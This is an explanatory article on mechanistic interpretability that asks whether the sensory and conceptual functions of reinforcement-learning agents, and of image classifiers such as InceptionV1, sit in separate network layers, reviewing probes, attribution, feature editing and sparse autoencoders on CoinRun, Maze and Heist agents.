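# Do the functions of a reinforcement-learning network line up with its layers? How sensory and conceptual processing are spread across depth

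## What would it mean for a network's functions to line up with its layers?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a board game, and receives a number, the reward, that is high when things go well. A training procedure then adjusts the agent so that high rewards come more often. In most modern agents, a neural network picks the actions through a long series of arithmetic steps that use thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights, so nobody can simply look up how the finished network arrives at an action. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the parts of trained networks. Most of their results concern networks that classify images or produce text, and the review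 *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists reinforcement learning among the areas the field should expand into.

An agent has several jobs. In Pong, it has to find the ball, work out whether the paddle will reach it in time, and choose a move. Since a network passes its input through a sequence of layers, we can ask whether each job has its own layers, with the early ones finding the ball and the last ones choosing the move.

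Whether a network's functions line up with its layers determines where to look when reading, editing or monitoring an agent. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) found one agent's detectors for game objects concentrated in a single layer. By changing the weights just after that layer, they made the agent much worse at avoiding one kind of hazard, with no measurable effect on its other abilities. If the detectors had been spread over five layers, the same edit would have affected only some of them, and a monitor attached to one layer would also have missed some.

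### From input to action

A policy network turns an observation into a choice of action. Hilton and colleagues built one that is small enough to walk through. It plays CoinRun, a side-scrolling platform game in which a character must dodge enemies and traps to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The network takes in a single colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, represented as 12,288 numbers, and outputs ten numbers.

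Eight layers lie in between. A layer is one step of the network's computation. It multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and, in every layer of this network but the last, replaces negative sums with zero. Some designs, including residual networks and transformers (the design behind language models), group several such steps into a block and repeat it many times. In transformers, a whole block counts as one layer. Depth is a computation's position in the sequence of layers, and a layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input.

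The first five layers of the CoinRun network are convolutional. Each layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, with one value per position. The first layer has 16 channels and the next four have 32 each.

If a channel's values are high wherever the image contains a vertical edge, "vertical edge" is the feature the channel responds to. Chris Olah, who led much of the early work on image networks, describes a feature in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* as an "articulable property of the input", and gives car detectors, curve detectors and floppy-ear detectors as examples. Sometimes no single channel matches the property but a weighted mixture of channels does, and researchers call that mixture a direction in the layer's activations. The match can be loose. For example, one direction in the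 CoinRun network responds both to coins and to a small square in the corner of the screen that encodes the character's speed.

The receptive field of an activation, the part of the input image that can affect it, grows with depth. In the CoinRun network, it is 7 pixels across in the first layer, 24 in the third and wider than the whole image in the fifth. These widths follow from the filter sizes and the steps between layers that halve the maps.

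The convolutional layers are followed by three dense layers, in which each number can depend on every number in the previous layer. The torso is the part of the network that all the outputs share, and the heads are the small parts that produce the separate outputs. In this network, the heads are two portions of the last layer. Nine of that layer's ten numbers form the policy head and are turned into the policy, which gives a probability for each of the nine available actions. The agent picks its next action at random according to these probabilities. The tenth number is the value, an estimate of future reward. The only reward in CoinRun is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value amounts to the chance of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per time step. A coin that the agent is certain to reach in 100 steps therefore counts for about 90% of a coin now.

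Hilton and colleagues trained the network for around 2 billion time steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent plays, and PPO compares the outcome of each action with the value estimate. It then adjusts the weights to make actions that went better than predicted more probable and the others less probable, and to move the value estimate towards the rewards that followed. These corrections start at the heads and run back through every layer. Nothing in this procedure assigns finding enemies to one layer and judging them to another.

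Many larger networks also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that a late layer can still use what an early layer computed. Hilton and colleagues removed these connections from the design they started with, so that all information would have to pass through every layer.

### Sensing, analysis and motor output

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda suggests mentally dividing a reinforcement-learning network into sensory neurons, analysis and motor neurons (a neuron is a single unit of a network). He gives this advice to newcomers in *200 COP in MI*, a post on reinforcement learning in a series he began in December 2022. The sensory neurons turn raw data into features. In Pong, they would compute the ball's position and velocity from the pixels. The analysis uses those features to work out what to do, perhaps using a model of the world or of the agent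 itself. The motor neurons convert the result into actions. These three jobs can also be called sensory processing, conceptual processing and action selection.

Nanda treats sensory and conceptual processing as different circuits, meaning different groups of connected features. He writes that they would ideally also be in different layers, but that things are often messy. Two distinct circuits can share a layer. For example, layer 1 may do some of the sensory processing and layer 2 the rest, while another part of layer 2 already does conceptual processing on layer 1's output.

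He offers this as a working picture in a list of tips, without an experiment to support it. He says it applies to models in general, not only those trained by reinforcement learning. He opens the post with a disclaimer that his expertise is in language models and that his views on reinforcement learning are "fairly uninformed". The post is useful for its vocabulary and for a guess that others can test.

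### Where sensing ends

Testing the guess requires a line between sensory and conceptual features, and where to draw it is partly a choice. A coin on the screen is plainly sensory because it is visible in the input, while a 70% chance of winning is plainly conceptual because it has to be inferred. The chess fact "this knight is attacked" is harder to classify. One could call it sensory, since anyone who knows how the pieces move can read it off the board without judging who stands better. One could equally call it conceptual, because it combines the positions of at least two pieces with the squares between them, and because it matters only for how a capture would affect the game.

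From here on, facts about what is present and where it is count as sensory, and facts about what that means for the task count as conceptual. A rough test is to imagine the same picture under different rules. The coin would still be in the same place, so its position is sensory. The knight might no longer be attacked if bishops moved like rooks, so an attack is conceptual, though only just. The ball's velocity in Pong stays sensory, as in Nanda's example, even though the network has to compare several still images to work it out.

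Whether sensory and conceptual processing overlap in a layer can depend on where we draw the line between them. Suppose a chess network locates the last few pieces in the same layer where it computes attacks. That layer does both kinds of processing if attacks count as conceptual, but only one if they count as sensory. Evidence of overlap is stronger when it comes from clear cases, such as a layer that is still locating objects but already estimates who is winning.

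### How researchers find out what a layer does

The most common tool is the probe, a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from one layer's activations. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents*, an overview of the field, formalizes this by defining a concept as a function Q that assigns every input x one of a fixed set of values, such as the number of rooks left on a chessboard. The probe must recover Q(x) from the activations at layer l alone. Researchers keep the probe simple, usually linear, so that it can succeed only if the layer already represents the concept in an accessible form. A more powerful probe might compute the answer by itself. Even when a simple probe succeeds, the network may not use the information that the probe found.

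Attribution starts from an output and divides it among the activations that contributed to it. In the version that Hilton and colleagues applied to CoinRun, the shares of all activations in a layer add up exactly to V(x) − V₀, where V(x) is the value for the current image and V₀ is the value the network would give if every activation in that layer were zero. A positive share raises the network's estimate of how well the agent will do, and a negative share lowers it. The overview warns that attribution has produced misleading explanations of agents and recommends it mainly for finding hypotheses to check by other means.

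Researchers use the logit lens to see what a network would choose partway through its computation. They feed an intermediate layer's activations directly into the network's output head, skipping the layers in between. This makes most sense where residual connections keep the activations in a similar format from layer to layer.

To settle whether a given set of activations matters to the output, a researcher has to change what happens inside the running network, which none of these three methods does. In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. Nanda suggests using pairs of inputs that are nearly alike but lead to different actions, since most of the network's behaviour then cancels out. Ablation, a cruder variant, sets the activations to zero.

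### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Saying that a network "goes from simple to complex" could mean that its features grow more abstract with depth. It could also mean that each function occupies its own run of layers, with a boundary where sensing stops and analysis begins, or that each layer has only one function. These are separate claims, but evidence of rising abstraction is often mistaken for evidence of the other two.

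Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They found that linear probes got steadily better at separating the network's target classes as they moved to deeper layers. They regarded this as an indirect effect of training, which requires separable classes only at the last layer. But a probe's score describes a layer as a whole. It can rise whether all of the layer's channels detect more abstract features or only half do and the rest still detect edges.

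A made-up agent with four layers shows that some of the claims can be true while others are false. It plays a platform game in which coins are the only yellow objects, so layer 1 can detect them by colour. Enemies have a more complicated shape, which the network can't assemble from edges until layer 2. Other channels in layer 2 combine the coins and the edges of the floor, both already available from layer 1, into "coin within one jump". Layer 3 uses the enemy detections to compute whether an enemy will reach the landing spot first, while some of its channels already favour jumping because the coin is near. Layer 4 combines these two signals to select jumping or waiting.

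| Layer | Sensory | Conceptual | Action selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edges, coins | | |
| 2 | enemies | coin within one jump | |
| 3 | | enemy will reach the landing spot first | early preference for jumping |
| 4 | | | jump or wait |

Every feature in this network is more abstract than the features it draws on, so abstraction increases throughout the network. But no function has its own separate block of layers, and layers 2 and 3 each perform two functions. Drawing the line between sensory and conceptual processing after layer 1 wrongly puts the enemy detectors on the conceptual side, and moving it to after layer 2 wrongly counts a judgement about the coin as sensory.

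Each layer could also have a single function without layers that share a function being next to each other. In a network with residual connections, layer 1 could find the coins, layer 2 could judge whether they are in reach, layer 3 could find the enemies from image data carried forward from the input, and layer 4 could choose the action. Sensing would then happen in layers 1 and 3, with analysis in layer 2.

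Functions other than sensing and analysis can also share a layer. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a Pong agent whose convolutional layers kept their random starting weights. It played at expert level with only three active neurons in the layer that feeds both the policy head and the value head. Neurons 42 and 47 take clearly different values for different actions. Their Fisher ratios, which compare the gaps between actions with the scatter within each, are 0.72 and 0.80. Neuron 54 has a ratio of only 0.014, but its activation correlates with the value estimate at 0.52. The paper concludes that the first two neurons mainly support the choice of action and the third mainly supports the value estimate.

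The neurons' roles may not be so neatly separated. Neuron 42's correlation with the value, 0.51, is almost the same as neuron 54's. Ablating neuron 54 also cut the agent's score from +19.4 to +7.4. Its role in the value estimate does not explain that drop by itself, because a trained PPO agent chooses its moves with the policy head and does not use the value while playing. If the experiment ablated the neuron after training, as seems likely, then neuron 54 must also affect the choice of moves, presumably in combination with the other two.

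## Do image classifiers keep one function per layer?

An image classifier identifies what a photograph shows. The belief that networks progress from simple features to complex ones comes largely from research on classifiers, much of it on a single network, Google's InceptionV1. InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a public collection of labelled images. About a hundred of these categories are dog breeds.

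An image classifier does only sensory work, since even its final answer describes what is present in the image. We can therefore use classifiers to check whether the easy parts of sensing, such as finding edges, and the hard parts, such as recognising heads, happen in separate layers, but not whether agents sense and judge in the same layers.

### The first five layers of InceptionV1

In 2020, Olah and his collaborators at OpenAI sorted all 1,056 channels in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families that respond to similar things. A family might contain a dozen channels that detect the same shape at different angles. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, a newsletter article about this catalogue, two families make up 85% of the first layer, while the fifth layer has more than a dozen families. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021)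 give counts for a few families in layers 4 and 5.

| Layer | Some of its families | Known shares of its channels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | edges, colour contrasts | 85% for the two together |
| 2 | edges regardless of which side is darker, colour contrasts, coarse patterns | |
| 3 | lines, corners, tiny curves, textures, spots of colour | lines about 25% |
| 4 | curves, small circles, eyes, triangles, black-and-white versus colour, fine detail next to blur, spots of colour | fine detail next to blur 6% (15 of 256), black-and-white versus colour 4% (9 of 256) |
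| 5 | object boundaries, small heads, fur, spirals and other shapes made of curves, spots of colour | curve-related shapes 6% (30 of 480) |

The families become more complex in later layers. Many edge detectors in layer 1 have a counterpart with the opposite weights, so one responds to a change from dark to light and the other to a change from light to dark. Some channels in layer 2 add the two together and detect the edge in either case. Layer 3 joins short pieces of edge into lines, corners and tiny curves.

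But the simple families remain after the complex ones appear. Detectors for a spot of colour on a different background appear in layer 3 and persist in layer 5, alongside detectors for object boundaries and small heads. Layer 5 also has many channels that fit neither description. Some seem to be early versions of detectors for animal body parts, but they still respond to much else. According to the catalogue, its taxonomy might be somewhat arbitrary, so the exact shares deserve some caution. Layer 5 would still contain a mixture under any sensible grouping, because a spot of colour is simpler than a head.

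### How one layer builds on another

Layer 5 contains ten channels that detect curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, worked out from the weights how the network builds them out of layer-4 channels, mainly line detectors and cruder curve detectors. The activation of a layer-5 curve detector at position p is

a(p) = max(0, b + Σ w_c(d) · x_c(p + d)).

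The sum runs over the layer-4 channels c and the 25 positions d in a 5-by-5 window. The activation of channel c is x_c, its weights are w_c, and b is a constant.

One layer-4 channel detects cruder curves at the same orientation. Its 25 weights are positive along an arc and zero or slightly negative elsewhere. The sum grows when a long curve runs through the window, because the channel then responds at several points along the arc. A layer-4 curve detector at a slightly different orientation often has its largest weights at the end of the arc that it matches best. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the sum, and the formula turns any negative result into zero. The same pattern of weights, rotated, produces the detectors for other orientations.

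The network compresses the layer-4 channels into a smaller number, sets negative values to zero, and then applies the 5-by-5 filter. For this account, Olah and colleagues multiplied the compression and the filter together and ignored the zeroing in between. Even so, the account seems good enough to build from. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand on the same principles, and its curve detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

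The step from layer 4 to layer 5 is very orderly, but curve detection is spread over several layers. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) found curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from the third to the sixth. Those in layers 3 and 4 also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, an error that disappears by layer 5. In layer 6, the detectors tend to respond to curves on particular objects. One channel there seemed to detect upward curves but also responded to curves at two other angles, which was puzzling. When the researchers checked which photographs activated it, they found that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. They describe layer 6 as a transition from abstract shapes to objects, where deciding what a channel detects takes a judgement call.

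Recognising dogs takes several layers too. *Zoom In* traces a circuit across four layers in which some channels respond to heads that face left and others to heads that face right. The two groups suppress each other over three layers, and then another set of channels responds to heads facing either way. Parts of heads also influence the later detectors through routes that bypass both groups. So in layer 5, the network has finished its general curve detectors while its head detectors are still crude. Nanda's guess about agents, that one circuit can start before another has ended, holds here for two sensory circuits.

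### Functions side by side in one layer

From layer 4 on, most layers of InceptionV1 consist of parallel branches. Each branch computes its own channels without access to the others, and the network joins their outputs at the end of the layer. Voss and colleagues found that related features are often in the same branch. All nine detectors for black-and-white versus colour in layer 4 are in a branch with only 32 of the layer's 256 channels. If the nine were placed at random, the chance of this would be about (32/256)⁹, or 1 in 134 million. In layer 5, all 30 curve-related channels are in a branch with 96 of the 480 channels, and the chance of that happening at random is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

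Voss and colleagues suspect that the branches specialise because of a feedback loop during training. Once the first part of a branch contains some pieces of curves, the second part can use them, which makes further pieces more useful in the first part. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it. Filter size could also explain the specialisation, since the two specialised branches use 5-by-5 filters and their neighbours use smaller ones. Voss and colleagues reply that layers 4 and 5 contain fairly similar features at the same scale, so if filter size alone were responsible, curves should also have ended up in the 5-by-5 branch of layer 4, and they did not. Filter size therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still contribute.

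Better evidence comes from InceptionV1, whose first two layers have no branches. Voss and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of the sizes of the weights between these layers to find the strongest pattern in which channels connect to which. That pattern separated colour from black and white. The same division appears in AlexNet, an older classifier whose first two layers are split into halves to fit on two graphics processors. Black-and-white edge detectors form in one half and colour detectors in the other, and this happens again whenever researchers retrain the network. Branches seem to make visible a division that also forms without them. The effect is clearer in some places than others, and in AlexNet's later layers it is so subtle that Voss and colleagues found it hard to tell from noise.

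A researcher who finds several functions in one layer may therefore still be able to separate them by channel. It is unclear whether this would work for sensing and judging, because the specialities found in these branches (colour, curves and three-dimensional shape) are all sensory.

Residual connections carry earlier results forward, so consecutive blocks can also act as parallel branches. Voss and colleagues typically see blocks specialise in very deep residual networks, such as one with 152 layers. One hypothesis they mention is that a layer's exact depth stops mattering much in such networks. If so, a block's position would be a poor guide to its function.

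### Vision transformers

Some of the progression from simple to complex features in convolutional networks is unavoidable. A channel in the first layer of InceptionV1 can't detect a head because its receptive field is too small to contain one. Vision transformers don't have this restriction because they cut the image into patches and use attention in every layer to let each patch take in information from any other. If small receptive fields were the only reason for the progression, it should vanish in these networks.

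Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared vision transformers with ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. They measured the average distance over which each attention head gathers information. The lowest layers had a mixture of short-range and long-range heads, while all heads in the highest layers were long-range. The transformers had to learn the short-range heads from data. Large models trained only on ImageNet, rather than on the much larger JFT-300M dataset, did not develop them in the early layers and performed much worse. Starting with local detail thus seems useful for recognising images, even when nothing in the design requires it.

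Raghu and colleagues also compared whole layers with a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. They fed the same m images to two layers and computed, for each layer, an m-by-m table of how similar its activations are for every pair of images. With K and L as the two tables,

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC centres both tables, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, apart from a constant factor. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the images in the same way, even if they use different channels to do it.

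In ResNets, the early and late layers formed stages with little similarity between them, whereas almost all the layers of a transformer were similar to one another. The lower half of a ResNet resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer, and the upper half resembled the next third. The last third of the transformer was less like any part of the ResNet.

Another experiment by Raghu and colleagues suggests that layers in an ordinary transformer resemble each other largely because residual connections carry earlier results forward, not because the layers all do much the same thing. They trained transformers without residual connections in one chosen block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to the layers after it, and performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle of the network. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer can therefore contain edge information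 that an earlier layer computed.

### Sparse autoencoders at every depth

Neither CKA nor a catalogue of channels reliably shows which features a layer contains. CKA compares whole layers, and a feature may not have its own channel. *Zoom In* describes a channel in one of InceptionV1's later layers that detects cars by their wheels and windows. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several channels that mainly detect dogs, so someone inspecting channels one at a time could easily miss it.

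More recent work uses sparse autoencoders to find such features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a longer list z in which nearly all entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z. In a common version,

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two weight matrices and b to bring the reconstruction x̂ close to x. Each entry of z is then a candidate feature that corresponds to a direction in the activations. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the same five layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were missing from the catalogue, as well as understandable features in channels that had seemed to make no sense. The shares in the catalogue therefore describe channels, and the mixture of features in each layer is richer still.

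*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the broadest survey so far, covering every layer of three vision transformers with about 6,600 hand-labelled features, 200 per layer. Colours and lines are common in early layers and objects in late ones, so features progress from simple to complex even without small receptive fields. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits within a single patch. Another, a few layers later, responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Curve detectors appear in the second layer.

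The survey describes this change as gradual. Its account is least certain for the middle of the network, where people found the features harder to understand. Some of those features respond to vanishing points or the gap between two objects, for example. If there were a boundary between simple and complex features, it might well lie there. Residual connections may also have carried a feature from an earlier layer to the one where an autoencoder finds it.

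Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, followed individual features through the layers of a twelve-layer transformer as it trained. They counted a feature as present in another layer, or at another point in training, if it ranked the images in nearly the same order there. To measure how concentrated a feature is, they turned its similarity scores into shares P₁ to P₁₂ that add up to 1, ignored weak matches, and computed

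λ = 1 + (Σ P_l log P_l) / log 12.

A feature's λ is 1 if it is found in only one layer, about 0.56 if it is spread evenly over three, and 0 if it is spread evenly over all twelve.

Järve and colleagues found that some features stay in one layer, some spread over many layers, and some migrate, meaning the layer where they are easiest to detect changes during training. Most migration happens early in training, and more of it is towards earlier layers than later ones. Deeper layers also stabilize sooner than shallow ones. These results cover only the transformer's summary token, which collects information for the final classification, so features in the image patches could behave differently.

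The image evidence supports the claim that features grow more abstract with depth as a tendency of whole layers, but not as a rule for every channel. It gives little support to the claim that each function has its own run of layers, because curve detectors extend through four layers of InceptionV1 and overlap with the first head detectors. Whether each layer has only one function depends on how finely we divide functions. The claim fails in the first layer if colour, edges and shapes count as separate functions, and it is true of every layer if all sensing counts as one function, but only because sensing is all a classifier does.

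## Where do agents that play from pixels recognise objects, and where do they judge them?

An agent that plays a video game has to recognise objects, as an image classifier does, and then judge what they mean for the game. In the agents researchers have examined, object detectors are mostly in the convolutional layers. Judgements are harder to find. Some happen in the same layers as object detection, and others probably happen in later layers that are difficult to interpret.

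### Objects in the CoinRun network

Hilton and colleagues searched all five convolutional layers of their CoinRun network for features. With image classifiers, researchers often adjust random noise until it strongly activates a chosen channel, which gives a picture of what the channel detects. Beyond the first layer of the CoinRun network, this method produced only featureless clouds of colour. They think this happened because the game requires little visual ability. A few pixels can be enough to tell a coin from a buzzsaw, one of the game's stationary obstacles, so the network can use shortcuts that work on the game's images but behave unpredictably on others. They therefore used a few thousand images from actual play instead.

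Their first tool was integrated gradients, a form of attribution. Let A(x) be the activations of one layer for the image x, and let F be the rest of the network up to the value, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

(∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα) ⊙ A(x),

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. To compute it, one turns all the layer's activations up together, from zero (α = 0) to their actual levels (α = 1). Along the way, one measures how much the value would change if a given activation rose slightly. The average of these sensitivities, multiplied by the activation itself, is that activation's share of the value. Hilton and colleagues used ten steps. Measuring the sensitivity only at the end could be misleading, because a network that is already sure it sees a coin may hardly react to more evidence of one, even if the coin accounts for much of the value.

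This gives a separate share for every channel at every position, which is too many numbers to inspect. Hilton and colleagues condensed them with non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the shares into a table M, with a row for each position in each sampled image and a column for each channel, and approximated it as the product of two smaller tables without negative entries, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each mixture is present at each position. Since the shares can be negative, they first separated the positive and negative parts and stacked them. The resulting mixtures were close to single channels, so the method mostly picked out the channels that mattered.

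In the third convolutional layer, which Hilton and colleagues call 2b, the four main mixtures responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. When they factorised the activations instead of the attributions, they also found detectors for walls, steps, the ends of platforms and the edges of boxes. The layers before 2b seemed to contain mostly memorised colour patterns, while features in later layers seemed to combine objects in ways that were hard to decipher.

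Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it. The network's mistakes followed the same pattern. In one case, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, and the network mistook it for a coin. The value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. In another, the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%.

Attribution doesn't show that layer 2b also judges the objects, because the function F contains all five layers that come after 2b. A positive share for a coin means that these later layers turn the detection of a coin into a higher value, but it doesn't show which of them does so. The sign of a share can also mislead. Suppose that coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, and that reaching this point should raise the value by 2%. The network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin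 and subtract 1% for the wall. The value would be the same, but in the second case the wall would look harmful.

### Five convolutional layers instead of twelve

The CoinRun network is a simplified version of IMPALA, a design for game-playing agents. Hilton and colleagues started with 12 convolutional layers, and the object features were spread across several of them, alongside features that were harder to interpret. With five convolutional layers, the object features were concentrated in one layer.

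This comparison is the study's most direct evidence on whether functions line up with layers. Both networks had to recognise the same objects in the same game, so whether recognition gets its own layer may depend on how many layers the network has. If so, a layer devoted to detecting objects would reflect the network's depth more than how agents work in general.

The evidence is thin, however. Hilton and colleagues mention the comparison in an appendix on the network's design, where they say this choice "seemed to make the most difference", but they don't measure how far the features spread. To help interpretability, they also added dense layers to leave more room for non-visual processing, removed the residual connections and changed how the network shrinks its maps between layers. Removing the residual connections could have had a similar effect without any change in depth, since these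 connections let a detector's output persist through later layers. Training networks that differ only in the number of convolutional layers would separate these explanations.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To check that the buzzsaw feature really detects buzzsaws, Hilton and colleagues removed it. If v is the direction of the feature in layer 2b, the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

deletes the part of any set of activations that lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. They multiplied the next layer's weights by P, so that this layer could no longer receive anything along v. As v was nearly a single channel, the edit came close to disconnecting that channel. They made a second network blind to left-moving enemies in the same way and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by what it collided with.

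| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures caused by buzzsaws rose about 34-fold, while other failures hardly changed. The second edit also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can turn around after the agent fails to notice them.

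In the last row, the buzzsaws were invisible, and the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the feature therefore had only about 39% of the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the edit but could not get beyond about 50% without damaging other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

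The network's other ways of detecting buzzsaws must also depend on layer 2b, because no residual connections bypass it. Layer 2b may contain a second, less obvious buzzsaw detector, or it may pass on fragments of shapes from which the fourth or fifth layer recognises the buzzsaw. In the second case, the network would still be recognising objects in layers that already combine them, which is the overlap Nanda described. The editing test can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

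### Why was only one layer readable?

Hilton and colleagues propose a diversity hypothesis to explain why they could interpret layer 2b but not its neighbours. According to this hypothesis, a network usually develops understandable features for one level of abstraction, such as the arrangement of objects, when its training examples vary enough at that level, and usually fails to develop them when the examples don't. CoinRun generates a new layout for each game level, so the positions of objects vary endlessly and a network needs general object detectors. But the game has only a few simple rules, and so few visual patterns that a network can memorise them.

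To test this, they trained networks on fixed sets of levels, two networks for each size of set. Two researchers then independently rated how interpretable eight features of each network were. The table shows averages, with the range of the four ratings in brackets.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 67% | 13% (6–23%) |
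| 1,000 | 74% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% (70–96%) |

Each of these networks completed more than 99% of its training levels. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many time steps remained in each level, relying on irrelevant background objects to do so. Networks that performed better on new levels were also easier to interpret.

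The ratings are rough. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters were not told how many levels each network had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly the value changed. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". When they retrained the agent with randomly generated graphics to make the images themselves more diverse, the pictures synthesised from noise did not improve.

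If the hypothesis is right, a layer that looks like a jumble may have only one function. The late layers of the CoinRun network could be only judging threats, but in a way so closely fitted to the game's few rules that nobody can recognise it. Randomising the rules as well as the layouts would test this. But both networks learned the same game, so diversity alone doesn't easily explain why object features spread out in the one with 12 convolutional layers and gathered in the one with five. If that observation holds up, depth must matter too.

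The hypothesis is also a reason to be cautious about results from agents that have played very few levels. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares attribution maps from five kinds of agents that played only 10 CoinRun levels, a tenth of the smallest set that Hilton and colleagues tried. These maps may reflect memorised levels as much as how the agents process the game in general.

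### A mouse in a maze

In Maze, a game from the same family as CoinRun, the agent is a mouse that has to find cheese. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines an agent that trained with the cheese in the top-right part of the maze. Several of the network's channels track the cheese's position. Researchers could change where the mouse went by copying in these channels' activations from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. But when the activations came from mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly headed for the top right, where the cheese had been during training.

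This network is much deeper than the simplified CoinRun network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) count 15 convolutional layers, with one of the cheese-tracking channels just after the eighth. At each of three depths, they grouped maze positions with similar activations across channels and coloured the maze by group.

In the first layer, individual channels showed only walls, paths and corners. The groups of activations also picked out the mouse and the cheese, so the layer already distinguished these objects even though no single channel obviously represented them. In the second layer, the region associated with the mouse seemed to be starting to spread along the corridors, with one group of activations following the path to the right and another the path upwards. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network might be starting a flood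 fill, a procedure that explores a maze by spreading outwards from a starting point. This would help it compute where each possible first move leads.

If Trim and Grayston are right, conceptual processing begins in the second of 15 convolutional layers, well before the layer with the cheese-tracking channel. The evidence is weak. It rests on looking at coloured images, and they call the concepts in this layer fuzzy. Receptive fields are still small at this depth, so the network could take only the first few steps of such a search. By the layer after the eighth convolution, their grouping method no longer worked well, placing much of the maze in a single group and many of the remaining positions in groups of their own.

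The maze agent also shows that an agent can recognise an object without pursuing it. In one maze, the pixels around the cheese strongly influenced the network's output, yet the mouse set off in the opposite direction, towards the top-right corner. The network had learned to respond to the cheese differently from how its designers wanted.

### Keys and a gem

In Heist, another game in the family, the agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, open the matching locks and reach a gem. Researchers trained a network with the same layout as the simplified CoinRun network, five convolutional layers followed by dense ones, to play Heist. They then fitted linear probes to most of its layers, one set to predict which object was the current target and the other to predict which direction to move.

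| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 2nd convolutional | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| 4th convolutional | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| 5th convolutional | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| 1st dense | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| 2nd dense | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| 3rd dense | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The researchers interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutional layers identify the goal and the dense layers plan how to get there. The first column falls after the convolutional layers, which fits that interpretation. The second column fits it less well, because the direction is almost as easy to read from the fourth convolutional layer (63.6%) as from the second dense one (67.3%). If only the dense layers handled navigation, the difference should be much larger.

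It is also unclear whether the first column measures sensing or judging. The current target counts as conceptual because it depends on the rules. If the agent had to collect the red key first, the same picture would have a different target. But the order of the keys never changes, so a linear probe could predict the target from which keys are still on the screen. The score of 96.6% in the second layer may show only that the network has detected the keys.

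The probe scores at the two ends of the network are hard to trust, because the probes probably failed to find information that was there. In the first convolutional layer, the probe did no better than chance, yet several single channels were each enough to identify the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, and others did the same for the red key or the gem. A probe with access to all the channels could have used those. In the last dense layer, the direction appears to be missing, although the agent plays almost perfectly and every decision has to pass through that layer.

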